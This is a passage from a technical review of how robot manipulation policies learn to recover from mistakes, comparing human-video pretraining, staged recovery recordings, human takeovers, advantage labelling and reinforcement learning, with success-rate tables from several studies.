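| With human video, hands estimated from one view | 24.7% |
| With human video, triangulated hands | 41.5% |

The single-view tracker gets the shape of the hand roughly right. Its joint estimates are off by an average of 16 mm after the estimated hand is aligned with the true one, but by 186 mm without alignment. Errors in depth can be larger than the hand's actual movement over one second. Adding noise of a similar size to the triangulated labels reduced success on two tasks from 48.3% to 20.0%.

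Accurate labels were not enough, because people also move differently from robots. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) calls this the motion gap and distinguishes it from the mismatch in format. Developers can write hand poses in the robot's action format, but the same numbers still mean different things for a hand and a gripper.

If a network learns to represent a bowl the same way whether a person or a robot is reaching for it, and uses the same final layers to turn that representation into movement, it has to produce the same movement for both, although they should move differently. In the cooking-video study, success was 17.5% when the network used the same layers to process human and robot actions, compared with 41.5% when it used separate layers.

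The study didn't measure recovery. Its labels for the human videos had a placeholder instead of a gripper command, so the videos couldn't directly teach a robot to reopen its gripper after a miss. But they did seem to improve the robot's aim. On five of the six tasks, every failure the researchers examined in policies trained without human video was a miss by a few centimetres. On those tasks, policies trained with human video failed much less often.

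### Recording recoveries from staged failures

*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether human recoveries help a robot recover, using four tabletop tasks: inserting a brush into a tube, sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and emptying it, fitting a disk into a groove, and stacking one cube on another. A person set up a failed state, such as a disk beside its groove, corrected it while recording from a camera on their head and one on each wrist, and then set up the next failure.

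People produced 517 usable recoveries an hour this way, or one every seven seconds, including setup, resets and discarded attempts. With teleoperation they produced 49 an hour. The speed comes from not having to steer a robot, since people recorded ordinary successes almost as fast, at 504 an hour. It also depends on the failures being quick to set up and correct. Cross-threading a screw and backing it out, for example, would take longer.

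### Copying the size of a correction but not its direction

Ge and colleagues don't train the robot to copy the human movements. They use the human clips to train a network that predicts four numbers, which describe how large the next part of the correction is and how it unfolds over time. These numbers are calculated in the same way for people and robots:

1. Take 16 positions of the working hand or gripper over the next 8% of the recording, which is about 0.4 seconds of a five-second clip.
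2. Subtract the first position from each, and divide by a scale factor for the hand or the robot.
3. Describe the resulting path as a sum of cosine waves and keep the four slowest components.
4. Each component has an x, y and z value. Replace these with their combined length, √(x² + y² + z²).

The last step removes the direction, so a hand that backs away by 4 cm and a gripper that moves 4 cm to the left with the same timing get the same four numbers after scaling. The robot learns which way to move from its own recoveries, where the network has both the four numbers and the robot's actions.

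Measuring everything from the first position should also make the numbers less sensitive to depth errors, because a constant error cancels out. This may be one reason the method works with the same single-view hand tracker that did poorly on the cooking videos.

However, the four numbers leave out rotation, and training ignores stretches where the hand moves less than 1 cm. A person backing out a screw mostly turns their wrist in place, so the method would learn little from such a clip. The problem is milder in the brush task, where corrections involve a lot of turning and the numbers for people and robots match less closely than in the disk task.

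The network also estimates the probability p that the robot currently needs to recover. To train this estimate, an annotator marks the point in each recovery clip where the correction ends and ordinary work resumes. The estimate then acts as a gate. If H stands for the network's internal features just before it chooses an action, and c for the four predicted numbers, the gate changes the features to

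H + p × (H ⊙ Γ(c) + B(c)).

Γ and B are learned functions, and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. When p is close to zero, the predicted correction has almost no effect on the action. When Ge and colleagues kept the gate always open, the success rate from a normal start fell from 80% to 70%.

### Human successes compared with human recoveries

Each policy made 20 attempts per task from a normal start and 20 from a failed state, so every percentage below is based on 80 attempts. All policies trained on 50 robot successes per task, plus the data listed.

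| Robot recoveries | Human clips | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0 | 300 successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 0 | 300 recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 | None | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 | 300 successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 | 300 recoveries, mixed directly | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 50 | 300 recoveries, full method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

In these tasks, more clean footage was not enough to teach recovery. The robot never finished from a failed state, whether it was trained on robot successes alone or with 300 human successes added.

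Replacing the clips of human successes with the same number of clips of human recoveries comes close to comparing edited with unedited footage. With the recoveries, the robot succeeded in 7 of 80 attempts instead of none. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but 7 successes are far too few for a useful robot.

Adding 50 robot recoveries made a much bigger difference, raising success from 0% to 52.5%. This also doubled the amount of robot data, and Ge and colleagues didn't test adding 50 robot successes instead. Still, it seems unlikely that more successes alone would have taken the robot from never recovering to recovering about half the time.

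Once the training data included the robot's own recoveries, both kinds of human footage seemed to help. Success from failed states rose to 65.0% with human successes and to 71.2% with human recoveries mixed in directly. Footage of successes can help because an attempt counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task after correcting the mistake. The difference between 65.0% and 71.2% is only five attempts out of 80 and could easily be due to chance. Putting the missing recoveries back into edited footage might therefore help little if developers train on it in the usual way.

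The full method used the same data as the direct mix, so the increase from 71.2% to 85.0% isolates the effect of the four-number target and the gate. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (60.5–80.0% and 75.6–91.2%). Each policy was trained only once, so a second run might give a larger or smaller difference.

An experiment with only 20 robot recoveries is better evidence that the human recoveries themselves matter. Ge and colleagues used the full method throughout and increased the number of human recoveries from 100 to 600, and success from failed states rose from 52.5% to 75.0%. They did not test the same method with robot recoveries alone, so we don't know how much the target and gate would help without human clips.

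### How many robot recoveries are still needed

Human recoveries are about ten times faster to record, so Ge and colleagues also compared mixtures that took about the same time to record, counting ten human recoveries as one robot recovery.

| Robot recoveries | Human recoveries | Success from a failed state, full method |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 60.0% (robot data only) |
| 70 | 100 | 70.0% |
| 60 | 200 | 76.2% |
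| 50 | 300 | 85.0% |
| 40 | 400 | 77.5% |
| 30 | 500 | 72.5% |
| 20 | 600 | 75.0% |

All the mixtures did better than robot recoveries alone, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The best mixture is the one used in the main experiment, so the method may have been tuned for it. Human recoveries can probably replace some of the robot recoveries, but not all of them. In *EgoSteer*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used robot corrections. They trained a policy on 9,606 hours of egocentric video and 187 hours of robot demonstrations, then refined it with corrections from people who took control of the robot.

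The EgoRecovery tests used the same types of failed states as the training, though not identical ones. For example, a robot that had practised realigning a disk had to realign one from a different position. The tests don't show whether it could also cope with a disk that had rolled away. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot dropped the brush out of reach or knocked over the tube, so the tests didn't cover recovery from serious accidents like these.

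The human recoveries were also staged, so like the staged mistakes in other first-person recordings, they don't show how people notice that something is wrong. Natural mistakes might show this, but the available counts include few of them.

Every recovery clip begins with the correction, so it is easy to predict when a recovery is under way. In the disk task, a simple rule based only on how much of the clip had passed could separate recovery from ordinary work almost perfectly. The gate's accuracy on these recordings is therefore weak evidence that it would detect an unexpected mistake in the middle of a task.

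Ge and colleagues say that human recoveries don't replace robot recoveries for handling contact, regripping an object or learning entirely new kinds of recovery. A robot may need to do all three to correct a crooked screw.

### Correcting the robot's own failures

Human video can also help a robot recover if the mistakes come from the robot itself. *Learning from Failure* describes Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), which uses a policy to propose actions, a dynamics model to predict their results and a value model to estimate how close each result is to success.

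1. Train all three models on about a million samples of human video, with each action described by the position and angle of the wrist and how far the hand is closed.
2. Let the robot interact with objects by itself for about three hours, and use these roughly 400 episodes to adapt the dynamics and value models to the robot.
3. Train the policy on 25 teleoperated demonstrations of the task.
4. Have the robot attempt the task 20 times while a person resets the scene and labels each attempt as a success or failure. Update the dynamics and value models with the results.
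5. For each moment in a failed attempt, look for a moment in a successful one that looks similar and has a similar value. If none is close enough, skip it.
6. Blend the actions the policy would generate in the two situations, using different weights, to get several candidates.
7. Predict the result of each candidate, and use the one with the highest value as the corrected action.
8. Train the policy on the successes and the corrected actions, then repeat from step 4.

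After two rounds, the average success rate over seven tasks rose from 40% to 81%, without anyone having to show the robot what it should have done.

Success on the five mobile robot tasks rose from 41.3% before the two rounds to 85.3% afterwards. Training on the same attempts without the corrections gave 62.7%, so about half of the gain came from the corrections and the rest from the extra attempts. When the researchers picked each correction at random from the candidates instead of choosing the one with the highest value, success was 52.0%, lower than with no corrections.

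To test recovery separately from avoiding mistakes, the researchers returned the robot to 30 failed states, had it carry out one candidate correction, and then let the original policy continue. The robot completed the task 19 times with the highest-ranked candidate, 10 times with the middle one and once with the lowest. So the models could usually rank good corrections above bad ones, even though some world models tend to predict success. One likely reason is that about 27% of the episodes used for adaptation in step 2 were failures.

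### What the human video contributed

The human videos seem to have helped by showing how objects move and how tasks progress. They did not have to supply the recoveries, and *Learning from Failure* notes that they contain few examples of the kinds of failure a robot has. On the five tasks, the final success rate was 52.0% without any human video, 85.3% with all of it, and 61.3% when the same amount of robot demonstrations replaced it.

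That comparison also changes how the policy was trained. When the researchers kept the policy trained on robot demonstrations and used human video only for the dynamics and value models, success rose from 61.3% to 69.3%. This smaller increase is a better estimate of what human video adds to the correction process, though with 15 trials per task it could be due to chance.

### Why most corrections come from near misses

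*Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier presentation of the same work, describes the method as correcting "near-failure but recoverable states". The later version shows how strongly the method favours such states. That version sorts 37 failed attempts and counts a deviation as small if the gripper was within about 3 cm of where it would be in a successful attempt.

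| State when the error began | Failed attempts | Attempts that produced training data | Share of moments used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small deviation | 14 | 14 | 55% |
| Large deviation | 15 | 10 | 24% |
| Task no longer possible | 8 | 3 | 18% |

The bias comes from step 5, which requires a similar moment from a successful attempt. Successful attempts rarely pass through states far from the usual path, so the robot has few examples to follow where it most needs them. Outcome filtering causes a similar shortage in a video collection. If no successful attempt included a crooked screw, DGAC would probably find no match for one and skip it.

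The method also produced corrections for some moments when the task was already impossible, though these made up only about 7% of the corrections used for training.

A crooked screw poses another difficulty because the method corrects only one sequence of 30 actions at a time. That may be enough to move a gripper 2 cm to the left before it closes, but backing out a screw, straightening it and driving it in again takes longer. The value may not rise until near the end, and the first 30 actions might even seem to make things worse because the screw is coming out.

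Human recovery clips might supply some of the missing examples for large deviations, since DGAC already describes human and robot movements in the same format. But its search compares camera images, and a hand holding a screw may look too different from a gripper to count as a match. Neither study tested this combination.

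## Training on failures without copying them

A recording of a recovery usually includes the slip that made it necessary, and behaviour cloning imitates both. Suppose that in a fifth of the recorded attempts, a robot closes its gripper beside a cup, reopens it and tries again. A policy that reproduces these actions in their recorded proportions learns to recover from a miss, but also misses a fifth of the time. Cutting out the misses prevents this, but then the robot has no examples of what to do after one.

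### Which frames to copy

Different parts of the same attempt call for different treatment:

| Part of the recording | Copy the action? | What the robot can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper approaches the cup | Yes, until the aim goes wrong | How to reach for a cup |
| It closes 2 cm to the left | No | Which action to avoid, and what follows from it |
| It rises empty | No | What a missed grasp looks like |
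| It reopens and returns above the cup | Yes | How to recover |
| It closes around the cup and lifts it | Yes | How to grasp, and how the retry differs from the miss |

Loss masking is the simplest way to treat failed actions differently from recoveries. Training maximises the sum of w · log π(a | o), where the weight w is 1 for actions worth copying and 0 for the rest. If a gripper closes on air and then reopens, the closing action gets a weight of 0, but the image of the closed, empty gripper stays in the training data as the observation that comes before the reopening.

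Deciding where the mask should begin can be hard, because the aim may have been off for a second before the gripper closed. Many policies also output actions in chunks, and if a chunk starts in the good approach and ends in the miss, the mask has to cover the end of the chunk.

A mask keeps the policy from copying the miss but doesn't teach it to avoid missing. UI-TARS also trained its computer-use agent to prefer the corrected action over the wrong one. This requires knowing a better action for the same situation. A robot that knows only that 2 cm to the left is wrong still doesn't know where to close its gripper.

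### Adding errors to clean demonstrations

Developers don't have to sort good actions from bad if software makes the mistakes and a person corrects them. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) added random noise to a person's commands while the person steered a robot. The robot strayed, and the person had to bring it back. The policy learned to match the commands the person gave rather than the noisy ones the robot carried out, so it learned from off-course states without learning the errors that caused them.

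The noise should resemble the errors that the trained policy will make. Laskey and colleagues first trained a policy on some ordinary demonstrations. They measured how far and in which directions its commands differed from the demonstrator's, then drew noise with the same pattern. They also scaled the noise up, because a policy trained on little data will probably stray further in use than it does on the recordings.

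In their test, a robot had to push groceries aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a bottle of mustard. Four people each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more under each of three conditions. The resulting policies succeeded 49% of the time without noise and 79% with noise scaled to three times the policy's measured squared error. Each condition had the same number of demonstrations, so the gain came from what they contained. When that noise was doubled, the success rate was 72%, and Laskey and colleagues suspect that the stronger noise was too much for the people steering.

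In *MILES* (Papagiannis and Johns, 2024), a person gives only one demonstration and resets the scene once. At each point in the demonstration, the robot moves to a random position up to about 4 cm and 4 degrees away, then tries to return in a straight line while recording images and forces. Only the return path becomes training data, joined to the rest of the demonstration. The robot collects ten such paths per point, which takes about a minute.

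Over seven tasks, the resulting policies succeeded in 87% of trials, compared with 71% for locating the object and replaying the demonstration. Most of the difference came from turning a key in a lock (90% versus 50%) and inserting a USB plug (70% versus 10%). For twisting a screw, the rates were 85% and 70%.

This still wouldn't teach the robot to free a cross-threaded screw. MILES trains the robot to return when its gripper is in the wrong place but the scene is undisturbed. If the robot moves something while practising, so that the camera image no longer matches the demonstration, it stops collecting data. When it later performs the task, it replays the remaining actions from that point without reacting to what it sees.

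### Taking over from the robot

Artificial errors may differ from the ones a policy actually makes. Developers can instead let the policy run and have a person take over when it is about to fail. In HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger that works this way, the operator usually tries to push the task forward from wherever the robot got stuck. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, gave operators two rules instead:

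1. Bring the robot back to a familiar state, then complete the current step.
2. End the attempt as soon as that step is complete.

The software marks on the camera picture where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations, so operators can see which states are familiar. Returning to a familiar state is often easier than completing the step from an awkward one. For example, a robot putting a shirt on a hanger can start from almost any position above the shirt, but the hanger has to enter the collar in one place. After returning, the robot can use its earlier training on the step.

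The second rule avoids recording later steps from states that the robot reached with the person's help and might never reach alone. In a simulated assembly task, ending attempts early improved the policy faster than letting the robot continue after the takeover.

RaC also uses a form of masking. If a person takes over, only the person's actions enter the training data, so the robot doesn't learn to repeat its mistake. If the robot finishes the task alone, the whole attempt enters the data, including any mistakes the robot corrected.

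Hu and colleagues tested the method on hanging a shirt, sealing a container with a snap-on lid, packing a burger into a takeaway box, and the simulated assembly. The real tasks took six to ten rounds of data collection and training. With five hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations, but the comparison is rough because the robots and set-ups differed. Hu and colleagues also report that, on their own robot, RaC needed at most half as much data as training on ordinary demonstrations to reach similar performance.

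The budget doesn't count attempts the robot finished alone, although somebody presumably had to watch them. It is therefore a better measure of how much a person had to demonstrate than of how long the person was present.

The project page for *RaC* includes an uncut two-hour recording of 60 shirt-hanging trials, 48 of them successful. In several of the shorter clips, the robot misses a shoulder of the shirt, backs off and tries again. Such retries can raise the success rate even if the robot's aim doesn't improve. If each try works half the time and the robot gets back into position after 90% of its misses, it succeeds within three tries about 83% of the time. This assumes the tries are independent, and a robot that misjudges the collar the same way each time gains much less from retrying.

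The average number of recoveries in successful runs rose from round to round, along with the success rate. This is consistent with retries driving the improvement, but the later policies had also trained on more data of every kind.

Hu and colleagues also found that only 3.7% of episodes in a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, included a return to a familiar state. In 16.6% of episodes, the operator completed a step directly from an off-course state. Both can be recoveries as this report uses the term, so at least 16.6% of the episodes contain one.

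### Labelling good and bad actions

RaC discards everything the robot did before a takeover, including the parts it did well. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that can use all of this data. The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed RECAP for policies that take images and written instructions.

A person labels each attempt as a success or failure. A network called a value function then learns to predict, from the images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success. Its output is the negative of that number, and a failed attempt gets a large extra penalty. The "advantage" of an action is how much better things went than the value function predicted. Over the next N steps it is

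A = −N + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the robot is above the cup with an estimated 40 steps to go, so V is −40. If ten steps bring V to −30, the advantage is −10 − 30 + 40 = 0. If the robot instead uses those ten steps to close its gripper beside the cup, and V falls to −65, the advantage is −35. If it then takes ten steps to reopen the gripper and return above the cup, and V rises to −45, the advantage is +10. With a threshold of −5, the approach and the recovery count as good and the miss counts as bad.

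Outcome filtering would discard the recovery if the robot later dropped the cup. RECAP can still label the recovery as good because it evaluates short stretches of an attempt separately.

In advantage conditioning, the policy trains on all these actions with an added line of input text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It learns what both kinds of action look like, and developers give it the positive label when they run it. They sometimes leave the label out during training, so the policy also learns the overall mix of behaviour. Actions by a person who takes over always get the positive label, which assumes that people correct mistakes well.

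The method depends on an accurate value function. If the value function is too optimistic, as Xu and colleagues found in Cosmos Policy, it could label a missed grasp as good, and the policy would then learn to reproduce the miss as a good action. Amin and colleagues show examples in which their value function's estimate drops at the moment of a mistake, but selected examples don't show how often this happens.

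### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. After training on its own attempts, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on espresso and the harder laundry task, and it failed about half as often. It succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except the harder laundry task.

These figures combine better recovery with fewer mistakes and faster movement. One experiment clearly tested avoiding a mistake. The robot started with a T-shirt laid out so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time, without any new demonstrations or human corrections. So developers can remove at least some specific mistakes without recording any recoveries.

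The best evidence that labels are a good way to use bad attempts comes from the easier laundry task. Amin and colleagues trained other policies on the same robot data with two established methods. Advantage-weighted regression gives actions with a low advantage little or no weight, so it works much like a filter. Its success rate was reasonable, but the robot was much slower than with RECAP. Proximal policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning, also did worse than RECAP. The comparison covered only one task, and RECAP's developers set up all three methods, so others might get better results from the alternatives.

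Another team adapted the method to a humanoid robot for shops in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026). Their value function uses only camera images and the written instruction, not the robot's joint positions. In principle, such a function could also score human video, marking a crooked screw as a setback and its removal as progress. It would first have to learn what success looks like with human hands, and the policy would still need action labels.

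### When retries have to enter training

The text used to train language models has a similar shortage. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that people who notice an error in an article they are writing delete it. Internet text therefore rarely shows a wrong step followed by its correction. Text also allows controlled experiments that would be very expensive with robots.

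The researchers used computer-generated school maths problems with step-by-step solutions. At each step, a program had a set probability of inserting a mistake, in which the solution started on a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet. After each mistake, the program added a marker for "go back" and then the correct step. The researchers trained models from scratch on solutions with and without these retries. Every model saw the same amount of text, so those trained on retries saw fewer problems.

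Compared with training on faultless solutions, training on solutions with a 50% mistake rate raised accuracy from 78% to 94% on one set of hard problems, and from 91.8% to 97.5% on average across all the tests. Masking the mistakes made almost no difference to accuracy (97.7%), but it reduced unnecessary retries at this high mistake rate. With a 20% mistake rate and no masking, the models retried less than 0.3 times per problem on average.

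The models didn't copy the mistakes much because the mistakes were random. Suppose two possible next steps are correct and eight are wrong, and half of the recorded steps are mistakes. Each correct step then appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely step picks a correct one. But if all the mistakes were the same wrong step, that step would appear 50% of the time and the model would pick it.

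A robot's training data may be closer to the second case. If an operator's view of the cup is slightly off, most misses will be on the same side. Masking or labelling then matters more than the maths experiment suggests.

The experiment also measured noticing a mistake separately from correcting it. A small detector added to a model trained only on error-free solutions could tell with 99% accuracy whether a step was possible. When the researchers used this detector to make the model try again, accuracy on another set of hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Training on retries raised it to 95%. The computer-use agents similarly noticed their mistakes but seldom corrected them.

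Ye and colleagues then tested whether retries can be added after initial training. They took models trained on faultless solutions and fine-tuned them on retries with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. This did not significantly improve accuracy, and the smallest versions made it worse. Training all the weights improved accuracy, but only with so much retry data that it took at least as much training as including the retries from the start.

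It is too soon to conclude that robots must also see recoveries early. RaC introduced them after the first round of training and succeeded, though it trained each new policy on the old and new data together. The computer-use model that improved after training on recoveries had already been through general pretraining, which may have included some corrections. Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0, used broad, imperfect data in pretraining and clean demonstrations in fine-tuning. The first stage can supply recoveries and the second can teach the robot to work smoothly, but we can't tell from this arrangement which stage a particular recovery came from.

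The best share of mistakes may also differ between tasks. The maths models benefited from mistakes in half their steps, whereas Bu and colleagues' desktop agent did best with far fewer corrections. One marker completely undoes a mistake in the maths problems, but an agent on a real computer may need several actions to undo one.

Invented mistakes worked almost as well as real ones in the maths problems. The most effective simple method took a later step from a correct solution, inserted it too early and marked it as a mistake. This required no understanding of the solution. The equivalent for video would be to invent a slip in a clean tutorial, but somebody would also have to produce its physical consequences and the movements that correct it.

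### What failures cost to use

Collecting RECAP's data takes a lot of robot time. Each round of box assembly used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a person could step in. With a ten-minute limit per attempt, that is at most 160 hours. People also had to judge the outcomes and reset the scene. The easier laundry task needed 300 attempts per round, or at most about 17 hours.

More data didn't always help right away. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. Amin and colleagues caution that taking over disrupts the robot's run, and that even experts don't correct it consistently. They think human corrections are useful for large mistakes but can't by themselves teach subtler things, such as speed.

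Policies that retry also tend to be slower. In the simulated assembly task, successful runs of the RaC policy took longer than those of policies trained on ordinary demonstrations. The extra time is worthwhile if the alternative is failure, but a robot that backs off whenever it is slightly unsure wastes time. RECAP limits this by penalizing every step, so an unnecessary retry has a low advantage.

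Avoiding retries isn't always faster or safer. In one successful run, a policy trained only on full demonstrations kept pressing with excessive force until the part went in. A test that counted only finished assemblies would have scored this run as a success.

Recorded failures also go out of date. A policy that has learned to aim no longer needs many examples of missed cups, but it may now reach a later step and fail there. RaC deals with this by collecting new takeovers in each round, and operators have less to correct as the policy improves. RECAP keeps old attempts, so its value function partly reflects how earlier policies performed. The value function may therefore rate a difficult state as nearly hopeless even though the current policy can handle it.

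The slips in internet video are not the agent's own, which may be one reason Bu and colleagues' agent gained so little from corrections of human mistakes.

### Reinforcement learning instead of recorded recoveries

In reinforcement learning, the agent generates its own examples of mistakes, and these stay up to date as it improves. RECAP applies reinforcement learning in batches. The robot collects attempts, the developers retrain the policy, and the robot tries again. On the easier laundry task, two such rounds without human corrections increased the number of garments folded per hour by 50%. This kind of practice can replace recorded recoveries for mistakes that the robot often makes and sometimes corrects.

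Training on failures works less well when the robot never finds the correction. Suppose one screw in 100 goes in crooked, and the robot frees a crooked screw by chance once in 1,000 tries. It would have to drive about 100,000 screws on average for one success. If recorded recoveries raised its chance to one in ten, it would need about 1,000. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP explores in a simple way, relying on chance variation in the policy and on human takeovers to find new solutions.

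Hu and colleagues expect, but haven't tested, that policies trained with RaC will be good starting points for reinforcement learning, because these policies have already learned to back off and try again. Reinforcement learning in Minecraft needed a similar starting point, learned from video.

Practice also requires someone or something to restore the scene. Papagiannis and Johns tested two reinforcement learning methods on their seven tasks without resets, and the methods succeeded in only 7% and 10% of trials. Both normally rely on resets, so the result shows how much they depend on resets rather than how well they can work. A person can put a cup back in seconds, but a robot that practises on cross-threaded screws will ruin some of the parts. Simulation avoids that damage, but the simulator must model the friction in the thread well enough for the recovery to work on a real screw.
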